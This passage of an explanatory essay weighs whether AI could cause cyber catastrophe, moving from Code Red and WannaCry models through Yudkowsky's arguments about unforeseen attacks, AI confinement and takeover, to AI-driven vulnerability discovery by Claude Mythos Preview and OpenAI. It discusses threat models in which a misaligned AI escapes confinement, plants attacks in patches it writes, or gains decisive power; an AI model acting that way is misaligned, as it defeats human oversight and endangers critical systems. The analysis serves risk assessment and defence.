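Staniford and colleagues found that *K* = 1.8 matched Code Red's spread on 19 July 2001 reasonably well. Suppose there are 360,000 vulnerable machines, about as many as Code Red infected, and the worm starts on one of them. The ratio of infected to uninfected machines starts at 1 to 359,999. When half the machines are infected, the ratio is 1 to 1, so it has grown by a factor of 359,999. This takes ln(359,999)/1.8, or about 7.1 hours.

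Code Red switched itself off that night and became active again on 1 August. The second time, *K* was only about 0.7. The program hadn't changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to slightly less than 40 per cent of its earlier level. With fewer targets, each random search was less likely to find one. The table shows the model's results for both situations, each starting from a single infected machine.

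| Hours since the start | Infected machines with *K* = 1.8 and 360,000 vulnerable | Infected machines with *K* = 0.7 and 140,000 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 16 |
| 6 | 43,000 | 67 |
| 8 | 300,000 | 270 |
| 10 | 358,000 | 1,100 |

Patching also protects people who haven't patched, because it slows the worm. In the right-hand column, the worm takes about 17 hours to infect half of its possible victims, which gives defenders most of a day to respond. In the left-hand column, they could easily overlook the worm for the first four hours and find after eight that it had infected most of the vulnerable machines. On 12 May 2017, the first NHS trusts reported problems in the late morning, and the decision that NHS England would lead the response wasn't settled until 6.45 pm.

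A worm can also be much faster than Code Red. In the example, infecting the first 10,000 machines takes about five of the seven hours. Staniford and colleagues noted that attackers could skip most of this stage by listing likely targets in advance. They thought a worm using this and other improvements could infect most vulnerable machines within an hour, and that the fastest design might need only tens of seconds.

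The model assumes that infected machines choose targets at random from the whole internet, that no firewalls block them, and that nobody patches or disconnects a computer during the outbreak. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) describes a model in which infected machines can also go dormant or recover, and it fits recorded WannaCry activity much better. The simple model suits NotPetya even less, because that worm moved through company networks with stolen passwords. The simple model is still useful for estimating how much time defenders have, but it can't predict the final number of victims.

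### An estimate of the worst case

In their 2004 paper "A Worst-Case Worm", Weaver and Paxson estimated the direct economic damage such an attack could do to the United States, including repair costs and lost working time. They assumed an attacker with the resources of a state, a flaw in widely used Windows services that defenders didn't yet know about, and a worm built to destroy data. Their estimate was between $52 billion and $103 billion, according to Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network operators.

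Donelan had doubts about the estimate because some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year, so companies might have budgeted for much of the work a worm would cause. Maersk's experience counts against this. Its $300 million loss, spread over tens of thousands of machines, comes to between $3,000 and $15,000 per machine, far more than a routine reinstallation costs. Axios attributes that loss to the whole incident, during which ports closed around the world, so it may include lost business. That would strengthen the point, because a company can keep working while it rebuilds a few computers a week but not while it rebuilds all of them at once.

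The 2017 attacks matched much of Weaver and Paxson's scenario. NotPetya was the work of a state, spread through Windows and destroyed data. But officials put the worldwide cost of each attack only at "billions", which suggests a total well below the $52 billion Weaver and Paxson estimated. At Maersk's cost per machine, $52 billion in damage would require roughly 3.5 million to 17 million infected machines, many times more than WannaCry and NotPetya infected together.

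This doesn't refute the estimate, because neither attack met all of its conditions. Microsoft had fixed the flaw two months before WannaCry, while Weaver and Paxson assumed that no fix existed. WannaCry reached far more computers than NotPetya, but its creators wanted ransom payments and had built in a way to stop it. NotPetya was meant to be destructive, but it mostly stayed inside the networks it had entered. A worm that searched the whole internet as WannaCry did and wiped computers as NotPetya did would have been much closer to the worst case, without needing a new attack class.

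### How society recovered

Neither attack was a catastrophe in the sense of essential services failing across whole countries for weeks. The NHS kept providing emergency care throughout WannaCry. Of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, 20 kept treating urgent patients over the weekend, and by Tuesday only two hospitals were still sending patients elsewhere. NHS England declared the incident over after a week. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, although the many cancelled appointments make it hard to be sure there was none. TNT took longer to recover, but by 17 July, less than three weeks after NotPetya struck, FedEx said all TNT depots were open again, with much of the work done by hand.

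The 2017 attacks are therefore good evidence that a known attack class can cause billions of dollars of damage when an attack spreads quickly and widely or is designed to destroy. They do not show that known classes are enough to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who believes they are has to explain why the next attack would be so much worse, or why recovery would fail.

Luck is part of the explanation. The researcher found WannaCry's kill switch within hours, and the attack began on a Friday, when most family doctors' practices were about to close for the weekend. WannaCry's creators could easily have left the kill switch out. They may also have been less cautious than most criminals. Weaver suggested at the time, in *Crying About WannaCry*, that the gang had made a mistake by hitting Russia as well as the West, because Russia often shelters criminals who attack only Western targets. The risk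 of losing that shelter would deter many criminal groups from releasing an indiscriminate worm, but not an attacker who wanted worldwide damage.

Defenders were also fortunate that they faced only one flaw and that it already had a patch. Immediately after WannaCry struck, Microsoft even issued a patch for Windows XP. Two days into the outbreak, 44 per cent of family doctors' practices in England had the patches they needed. They managed this because their IT suppliers had only one urgent job. An attacker with dozens of equally serious flaws, some still unpatched, could release a new worm each time defenders had nearly dealt with the last.

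## The argument that superhuman AI would invent unforeseen attacks

WannaCry and NotPetya used methods that defenders already understood. Some of the people most alarmed about AI expect a system far more capable than any human to use methods that nobody has thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its president, Nate Soares. The book's core argument, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Yudkowsky's case for unforeseen attacks is spread across several texts, and few of the examples in them involve a new attack class.

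### Yudkowsky's texts and their examples

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue in which Coral, a security professional, explains why secure software is so hard to write. Coral imagines a system that accepts one kilobyte of data at a time, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs. If 10^100 of these made the system do something its designers didn't intend, they would still be so rare that a system receiving a billion random inputs per second wouldn't receive one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the system can aim for them, so a designer who has only seen it handle everyday inputs knows very little about how it will behave under attack.

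Coral then distinguishes two kinds of caution. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one, for example by hiding the file of users' passwords in a protected part of the disk. The deeper skill is "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions rather than against external adversaries". Someone with this skill dislikes having to assume that nobody can read the file, so they store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that lets the computer check a password but that nobody can feasibly unscramble. An attacker who reads the file in a way nobody imagined still doesn't have the passwords. In Coral's other main example, which is just as mundane, companies sent automatic emails from invented addresses at donotreply.com and assumed that any replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving bank statements and information about military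 bases in Iraq.

Yudkowsky made a more ambitious claim on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* covers agents whose strategies people can't predict, such as a chess program that plays better than they do. A companion page, *Strong uncontainability*, covers agents that rely on facts people don't know. Someone from the tenth century, asked how to cool a house, might suggest diverting a stream through the living room but could not suggest an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature. If a superhuman AI similarly relied on facts that today's engineers don't know, they might read its plan of attack without recognizing the danger.

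In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how to confine an AI, which is a different problem from protecting the computers it might attack. They write that a fully isolated AI would be "safe but useless", and that companies won't isolate their AI systems anyway. According to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the printed chapter, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten people. In the book's fictional scenario, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* discusses, an engineered virus causes the catastrophe rather than a cyberattack.

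Yudkowsky mentioned Rowhammer in a comment on Critch (2022), *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a forum post in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined a future where the whole internet becomes "way more secure". Yudkowsky asked whether this meant that superhuman AI had made every system unhackable, even through "hardware vulnerabilities like Rowhammer that violate the logical chip invariants", the rules that software designers expect a chip always to obey. The dialogue, the two Arbital pages and the supplement's page on confinement don't mention Rowhammer. It is the only new attack class among these examples. The password-file theft and buffer overflows that Coral discusses are old ideas, and the air conditioner is only an analogy. The research on Rowhammer and Spectre is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than most of what these texts offer.

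### The argument step by step

Put together, the texts suggest an argument of roughly this form:

1. Defenders' understanding of their own systems is incomplete.
2. Attackers and researchers have repeatedly found the gaps.
3. A much smarter searcher would find more of them.
4. Nobody can list the remaining gaps in advance.
5. Therefore, no present assurance that a system is secure holds against such a searcher.

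Few people would dispute that defenders' understanding is incomplete. Experts in other fields have the same problem. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. Its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Ian Klatzco doubts that computer security is solvable. Even if programmers eliminated every software bug, Klatzco expects attackers to keep finding leaks where the chip meets the physical world until physicists thoroughly understand physics.

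Coral's own advice shows how easily a list of assumptions can omit an important one. Coral wants Amber to replace the vague belief that nobody can guess a password with factual claims she can check. For example, each password might have at least 50 bits of entropy, or about 1.1 quadrillion equally likely possibilities. The system might accept one guess per second on each connection, and the attacker might keep up 300,000 connections for a month. This allows about 780 billion guesses, or roughly a 1 in 1,450 chance of guessing a given password. The arithmetic is correct, but an attacker who copies the file of password hashes can test guesses on other computers, where the one-second limit doesn't apply. At a billion guesses per second, they would try every possibility in 13 days. Coral worries about stolen files elsewhere in the dialogue but leaves them off this list.

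An incomplete understanding can still be enough to rule some things out. Arbital notes that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, if it can't affect anything outside the game. *Strong uncontainability* similarly accepts that no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Chemists don't know everything about lead, but they know enough to be confident of that.

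People have also repeatedly found gaps, such as Rowhammer, Spectre and return-oriented programming. However, nearly all the zero-days in Stone's review were new instances of old ideas.

A much smarter searcher would plausibly find more gaps, but the support for this claim is mostly analogy. *Strong uncontainability* points out that people in the twentieth century could do things that people in the tenth could not have recognised, even though both belonged to the same species. A superhuman mind should presumably have a larger advantage still. But inventing the air conditioner took centuries of building pumps and engines and measuring how gases behave, so the comparison is better evidence for the power of accumulated knowledge than of thought. An AI could accumulate knowledge too, perhaps very quickly, but it would have to get some of it from experiments.

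Arbital also makes the more modest claim that an AI can surprise people without being smarter than they are, if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to handle. This could matter sooner, because a new attack class wouldn't necessarily require a superhuman AI. However, Coral concedes that an attacker's intelligence makes no difference if a system has no way to misbehave at all.

The fact that nobody can list the undiscovered gaps does not mean that no assurance holds. Hashing, Coral's favourite defence, protects well-chosen passwords against every way of stealing the file, including ways that nobody will discover for decades. If defenders could protect themselves only against attacks they had already imagined, the deeper skill that Coral recommends would be impossible. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that an assurance of security is only as good as its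 assumptions. Defenders have good reason to worry about this, since many systems in use today depend on many assumptions that nobody has written down.

### From an unknown class to decisive power

Even if the weaker conclusion is right, it falls well short of showing that a catastrophe would follow. Someone who expects a superhuman AI to win through an unforeseen attack has to believe that an undiscovered class of attack exists, that the systems that matter are vulnerable to it, that the AI could find it without years of experiments, and that using it would give the AI decisive power.

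Undiscovered classes of attack very likely exist. Memory corruption, SQL injection, Rowhammer and Spectre were all unknown once, and there is no reason to think the most recent discovery was the last. It is much less certain that a particular system is vulnerable to an undiscovered class. Spectre, for example, is of little use against a controller that runs only the code its maker built in.

People have long disagreed about how much an AI could discover by thought alone. Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence might arrive at general relativity from a few frames of video. In the comments on the newsletter Understanding AI, one reader cites a physicist's detailed rebuttal, while another suggests that doubters write down how much evidence they think the theory needs and then study how Einstein derived it.

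An AI could test attacks on computers more easily than the designers of Castle Bravo could test their bomb. They had to set it off to learn that they were wrong, but an AI already runs on computers it can experiment on, and each trial may take only milliseconds. The AI would still need the right equipment, because results from one type of processor or memory module often don't carry over to another. An AI with access to a large data centre could test the hardware there, but might know little about the controllers in a foreign power station.

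The claim about decisive power has the least support, and the record of Rowhammer and Spectre does not strengthen it. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

An example with invented numbers shows why these distinctions matter. Suppose that any given undiscovered class has a 50 per cent chance of affecting the systems that matter. If it does, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of finding it in time, and the discovery then has a 20 per cent chance of giving the AI decisive power. If there is only one such class, the overall risk is the product of these, 5 per cent. If there are 20, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them is enough is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Nobody knows how many undiscovered classes there are.

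An argument from unknowns is therefore hard to refute and gives no probability. If sceptics show that one proposed attack would fail, believers can reply that the real one will be something else. *Strong uncontainability* lists as an open question whether anyone could reasonably be more like 20 per cent or 80 per cent confident of having contained an AI under the best conditions. A security engineer might answer that designers must show a system is safe regardless, because an attack can succeed even if nobody has estimated its likelihood. That is a good rule for designing a bank's computers, but it is less useful for deciding whether to spend money on unforeseen attacks or on ordinary bugs, which depends on how likely each is to cause a disaster.

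### Small and closed systems

In a reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 comment, an engineer objected to the use of Rowhammer as a decisive example. The engineer wrote that the attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, know which bits to flip, and run their own code on the machine for minutes or even days. During that time, the machine must not crash or repair its memory too quickly. The engineer concluded that people can build effectively unhackable systems without superhuman help. Such a system would use specialised hardware, run only code that nobody can change, accept very few kinds of input and have several computers that check one another.

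Part of this reply is weaker now that Lin and colleagues have shown that error correction doesn't always stop Rowhammer. But in all the attacks that gained control of a computer, the attacker still had to run code on it, which a closed system doesn't allow.

The engineer's point about several computers holds for Rowhammer but not for every kind of attack. Suppose three computers do the same calculation and use the majority answer, and an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same wrong answer in any one of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that it does so in at least two is about 3 in a million. But failures caused by a programming mistake aren't independent. Three copies of a program with the same missing length check will overflow in the same way when they receive the same input, and all three will give the same wrong answer.

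Another commenter replied that closed systems can do only some jobs. In the commenter's view, a device that plays tic-tac-toe could be practically unhackable, but probably not a system that watches the world's computers for rogue AI, takes in data from untrusted machines and needs frequent updates. The engineer thought design mattered more than the task. Yudkowsky makes some allowance for simple systems. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to the 2017 dialogue, Coral says that somebody with only ordinary paranoia might manage to protect a very simple internet-connected system by following standard practice and using well-tested software. Coral is mainly concerned about new and complicated systems.

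Much of the disagreement is about how many of the systems society depends on could be small and closed. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that an isolated AI would be useless doesn't settle this, because other machines can be useful in isolation. A safety switch in a power station can work without an internet connection. But the people who run the station also use email, accounting programs and remote maintenance tools, and NotPetya entered some companies through an accounting program. The engineer showed that closed systems are possible, but many essential services don't work that way now, and rebuilding them would take years.

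### Defenders with AI, and AI as normal technology

Defenders would probably have advanced AI too. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for defences that "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves. In computer security, this would mean using AI to make ordinary systems harder to attack, so that nobody has to find and stop every attacker. One commenter doubted that such defences arrive in time, arguing that if defensive AI naturally stayed ahead, someone would have built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

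Yudkowsky and Soares have a deeper worry about relying on AI for defence. They compare checking a superintelligence's invention to checking a machine built by aliens who want to trick you. If the AI is untrustworthy, the patches it writes may contain attacks. This is a serious problem for large inventions that people don't understand, but less serious for a typical patch, which may be a few lines that add a length check. People can read such a patch, and other programs can test it.

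In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a contest between humanity and a superhuman opponent. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". According to a summary of the paper, they consider superintelligence an incoherent concept once capability is separated from power, and they attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. Their argument is most persuasive against the claim about decisive power. An AI that discovered something like Spectre would demonstrate capability, but to use it to control a country's electricity, the AI would also need access, equipment and a way to keep the defenders from recovering.

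The same summary lists many ways to control AI, including monitoring, circuit breakers and least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. Several of these don't require anyone to foresee the attack. If a hospital's booking program can't reach the pharmacy's computers, an intruder in the booking program can't easily reach them either, however the intruder got in. A new attack class could still break whatever enforces that limit, much as Spectre broke the barriers between programs. Using several different kinds of barrier is safer because a single discovery is less likely to defeat them all.

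Narayanan and Kapoor also regard arms races between attackers and defenders as a normal result of new technology. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising their view, gives the examples of locks and lockpicks, and viruses and antivirus software. These races did not end in disaster, but each side had time to respond to the other. Processor makers have had years to replace their failed defences against Spectre. If attackers had been causing serious damage throughout those years, the fact that such races are normal would be little comfort.

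Another part of their theory may even favour attackers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the paper, Narayanan separates inventing a technology from turning it into products and from its spread through society, and notes a big gap between AI models and useful products. If that gap is wide, hospitals and water companies will be slow to adopt defensive AI, and a criminal group or a rogue AI doesn't have to wait for them. Many NHS trusts had not installed a free patch two months after its release, so they probably wouldn't adopt a new kind of defence any faster. But a few companies write most of the world's operating systems and browsers. If those companies adopt AI early, they can protect many slower organisations that don't use it.

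A review in the legal journal Jotwell concludes from the essay that anything people do now to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to be aimed at the wrong target. This is a reasonable objection to building a defence against one particular imagined attack, but a much weaker one to reducing the number of assumptions a system depends on, keeping backups offline or installing patches faster, because these measures also help against ordinary attacks.

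*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is one of several replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish its author admits to sharing. That may well be so, but it has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

### Two mistaken inferences

Those who fear a superhuman hacker sometimes argue as if a disaster required a new attack class. Yudkowsky's 2022 comment tends toward this. It challenged the hope of a "way more secure" internet by bringing up Rowhammer, an exotic attack with many practical limits, and this allowed the engineer to give a strong reply. Yudkowsky could have asked whether anyone had eliminated buffer overflows, which would have been difficult to answer. Coral avoids this mistake in the 2017 dialogue. When Amber asks whether it would be better to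 worry about weak passwords than about buffer overflows, Coral says that a designer has to deal with both.

Other alarmed writers don't rely on new kinds of attack. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes AI systems that are only about as capable as people. Since training such a system costs much more than running it, a company that could afford to train one could run a very large number of copies. If these copies worked together, they might outnumber humans and have more resources. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that widely available AI hackers would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, which could be true even if nobody ever discovered another attack class.

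Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence about computer security also consists largely of familiar problems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that companies can't be trusted to confine their AI, citing a break-in at American telecommunications companies and a study that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks for building on language models. Nineteen of the vulnerabilities let an attacker run code remotely. Neither example suggests a new attack class, and they support the worry about ordinary flaws at least as well as the worry about unforeseen attacks.

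Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they show that exotic attacks are impractical and conclude that AI hacking isn't much of a danger. *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a critique of a fictional AI takeover, argues that if anyone could find serious bugs in the Linux operating system or in common processors, specialised teams would already have done so. It adds that new exploits such as Spectre turn out to be very minor. The point about Spectre fits the known record of harm fairly well, but it has no bearing on ordinary bugs. The claim that specialists have already found all the serious bugs doesn't fit the record, since attackers use new zero-days every year.

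The engineer who answered Yudkowsky comes close to the same mistake. After explaining why Rowhammer is impractical, the engineer complains that researchers announce a new hardware attack every few weeks while real attackers still leave infected USB drives for people to find, or let them download the malware themselves. This is a good reason not to worry about Rowhammer, but it doesn't address the concern about scale, because an AI that could run such simple attacks on millions of organisations at once would not need Rowhammer.

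## Claude Mythos Preview: thousands of new bugs of known kinds

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. In about a month of testing, Anthropic's researchers had used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could start fixing their software before similar models became widely available. These findings are much stronger evidence for the worry about scale than any forecast, but nearly all the flaws that Anthropic has described belong to classes that defenders have known for decades.

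### A simple set-up

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needed little specialised equipment. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection, then gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to test each guess. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described a bug and demonstrated it.

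The researchers ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file to focus on, so that they wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. The model had already rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. A final copy of the model checked each report and discarded trivial problems.

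Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory corruption, partly because operating systems and browsers are largely written in programming languages that allow it, and partly because such flaws are easy to confirm. A tool can detect when a running program reads or writes outside its proper memory. The researchers used this tool with an earlier model and sent Mozilla 112 bugs in its Firefox browser, all of which were real. Severity takes more judgement, and outside experts who reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports agreed exactly with its rating in 89 per cent of cases.

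### Mistakes that survived for decades

The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD's developers added a feature that lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, such as parts 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so the sender has to resend only the gap. The sender keeps a list of these gaps. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but didn't check the start.

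On its own this was usually harmless. But the numbers that label the data start again from zero after reaching a maximum, like an odometer, so "earlier" and "later" make sense only for numbers fairly close together. Given a starting number far from the others, the code would treat the same point as both before and after a gap. It would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash the computer.

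Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it repeatedly this way, but could not take it over. The bug had been there for 27 years. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, although, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

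Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame and reserves one number to mean "no section here". Nothing stopped the count from reaching that number, but an ordinary video never comes close, so random files were very unlikely to expose the flaw, as with the rare harmful inputs in Yudkowsky's dialogue. The flaw is not very dangerous, since Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working exploit from it.

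A third flaw was much more serious and almost the same as the missing length check in the office printer. The file-sharing service in the operating system FreeBSD copied data from an incoming message into a buffer that could be too small for it. Without help after the initial request, Mythos found the flaw, which was 17 years old, and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of an affected server. The exploit uses return-oriented programming, which Shacham described in 2007. FreeBSD has a mitigation that can detect overflows like this one, but the version in use covered only some kinds of buffer, not this one.

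### From flaws to working exploits

Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos was announced, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times.

The figure of 181 is the number of successful attempts, not of different flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox. The target was also a test program that imitated part of the browser but lacked its sandbox, the barrier meant to contain an attacker who has taken over a web page. The result shows a large jump in skill, but not that Mythos had 181 ways into a real browser. In separate work, however, the model wrote an exploit that chained four flaws and escaped the sandboxes of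 both a browser and the operating system.

Linux was harder to exploit. Mythos found many memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger from another computer. But even after several thousand scans, it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did succeed at local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine gains full control of it. In nearly a dozen cases, it did this by chaining two to four flaws.

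A worm like WannaCry can't spread with a local exploit alone, because the attacker must already have access to the machine. The FreeBSD exploit works remotely, but only against machines that run a particular file-sharing service.

Mythos could also exploit flaws that other people had found and fixed. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled person has typically needed days or weeks to write such an exploit from the patch, which shows where the mistake was. An attacker who can write an exploit within a day of each patch can attack slow organisations, such as the NHS trusts in 2017, for nearly all the time they take to install it.

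### Defences that rely on tedium

Some mitigations make an attack impossible unless the attacker finds another flaw. Others only make it slow and tedious, and they work because human attackers get bored, run out of time or move on to an easier target. Carlini and colleagues expect this second kind to become much weaker, because language models run at large scale get through the tedious steps quickly.

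Suppose a mitigation makes one step of an attack fail 99 times out of 100. Someone who gives up after ten tries has about a 10 per cent chance of getting past it (1 − 0.99^10). A program that makes 500 tries has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^500). If the mitigation reduces the chance of success to zero, extra tries don't help.

Carlini and colleagues' examples of hard barriers are the rule that no memory may be both writable and executable, and the placement of the kernel at a random location in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to aim. Their results make the distinction less clear. Mythos got past the randomisation by finding a second flaw that revealed the kernel's location. A barrier that requires a second flaw is hard when flaws are scarce, but when a model can find them easily, looking for one becomes another tedious step. Linux's defences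 against remote attack did hold up against thousands of scans, so some combinations of barriers still stopped a tireless attacker in April 2026.

### OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws

Seven months later, a much larger search of the same kernel gave a better idea of the costs. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes an automated system that searches for vulnerabilities, verifies them, assesses whether they are exploitable and writes patches. In one run, the system confirmed 948 local privilege escalation flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's model prices, or about $1,280 per flaw, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

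Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system identified 1,724 flaws, so it gained administrator rights through 55 per cent of them. Human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them to Linux maintainers. In April, exploiting flaws with Mythos had cost up to $2,000, and others had already found those flaws. OpenAI's lower figure also covers finding the flaws and writing the patches.

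An attacker with an ordinary account on a Linux machine needs only one of the 948 exploits to take control of it. The other 947 make the attacker harder to stop, because defenders have to fix every flaw, and an attacker with a private stock of them can move to the next one whenever a patch arrives.

The maintainers' workload has grown accordingly. According to TechSpot (2026), each new release of the Linux kernel fixed about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities for several years, but the number has now reached nearly 2,000. In addition to the bugs found with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in Linux and other large open-source projects.

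### How novel the findings are

The results fit mostly into the two lowest degrees of novelty.

| Degree of novelty | Published examples |
|---|---|
| New flaw of a known class | The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD (Carlini and colleagues) |
| New chain of known steps | Linux and browser exploits that combine up to four flaws (Carlini and colleagues) |
| New technique for exploiting a known weakness | At least 10 techniques in OpenAI's Linux work (Slashdot) |
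| New attack class | None in either study |

Carlini and colleagues likewise consider Mythos's exploitation techniques well understood, even though the flaws and the ways it combined them were new. They take little comfort from this, because most human attackers don't invent techniques either. Stone's review of the 2021 zero-days supports that claim about human attackers.

The 10 previously unknown techniques in OpenAI's work go further and belong in the same row as return-oriented programming, though techniques in that row can differ in importance. Shacham's technique undermined a mitigation on many systems, but a trick that works in only one part of the Linux kernel would also count as a new technique. Still, an AI system has now invented techniques of its own in this area, while searching for ordinary bugs.

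### The race to find flaws first

A flaw is most dangerous when attackers know about it and defenders don't. A simple model shows how AI could make this situation more common or less. Suppose that attackers find a share *a* of all the flaws in some software and defenders find a share *d*. If each side's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other side has found it, a share *a*·*d* is known to both. The share that only attackers know is therefore

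a − a·d = a(1−d)

If both sides have the same tools and put in the same effort, they find the same share of the flaws, *x*, and attackers alone know *x*(1−*x*) of them. This share equals 1/4 − (*x* − 1/2)², so it is largest, at one quarter, when each side finds half of the flaws. The table shows the numbers for software with 1,000 flaws.

| Share that each side finds | Known only to attackers | Known to defenders | Known to nobody |
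|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 810 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 90 | 900 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 990 | 0 |

Better tools for everyone thus help attackers at first and defenders later. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) calls this general pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Carlini and colleagues similarly expect language models to favour defence in the end, after a difficult transition. They note that fuzzing helped attackers, as people had feared, but is now an essential tool for defenders.

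Nobody knows how many flaws today's software contains, so nobody knows how far along the curve it is. The rapid rise in Linux fixes suggests that many flaws were still left to find. Even in the bottom row, a capable attacker could do a great deal of harm with 10 flaws that nobody else knows about.

Giving defenders a head start considerably reduces the number of flaws that only attackers know, which is the argument for giving them a model like Mythos first. If defenders have found half of the 1,000 flaws when attackers have found a tenth, attackers alone know 50, compared with 450 if the positions are reversed.

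In the model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers once defenders find it. But attackers can still use that flaw on computers that nobody updates, such as the ones WannaCry spread among. They can learn where the flaws are from the defenders' patches, so they can use everything that either side has found, which is *a* + *d* − *a*·*d* of the total. If each side finds half of 1,000 flaws, attackers can use 750. If each finds nine tenths, they can use 990. Better bug-finding therefore makes neglected computers steadily less safe, even though it makes well-maintained ones safer in the long run.

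The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If each side finds half of the flaws, attackers have no secret flaws when the two halves are identical and 500 when they don't overlap. Defenders are therefore better off if their tools find the same flaws as the attackers' tools.

In a comparison by the security company Echo, three AI models found 121 issues between them, but only one was found by all three. This overlap alone doesn't show whether the models favour the same flaws, because we would also need to know how many flaws the software had. If it had about 320 and each model independently found 15 per cent of them, we would expect a result like this. If it had 3,200, independent models would almost never all find the same flaw, so a single shared issue would be a sign that they favour the same ones. Still, the result is a good reason for a company not to assume that one scan with one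 model has found whatever an attacker with a different model would find.

Other evidence suggests more overlap. About a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI found were being discussed in public (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*), and different people discovered the PHP flaws of October 2026 at about the same time. Discoveries are probably not fully independent, because some flaws are easier to find than others. More overlap would leave attackers with fewer secret flaws than the formula predicts.

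### Project Glasswing

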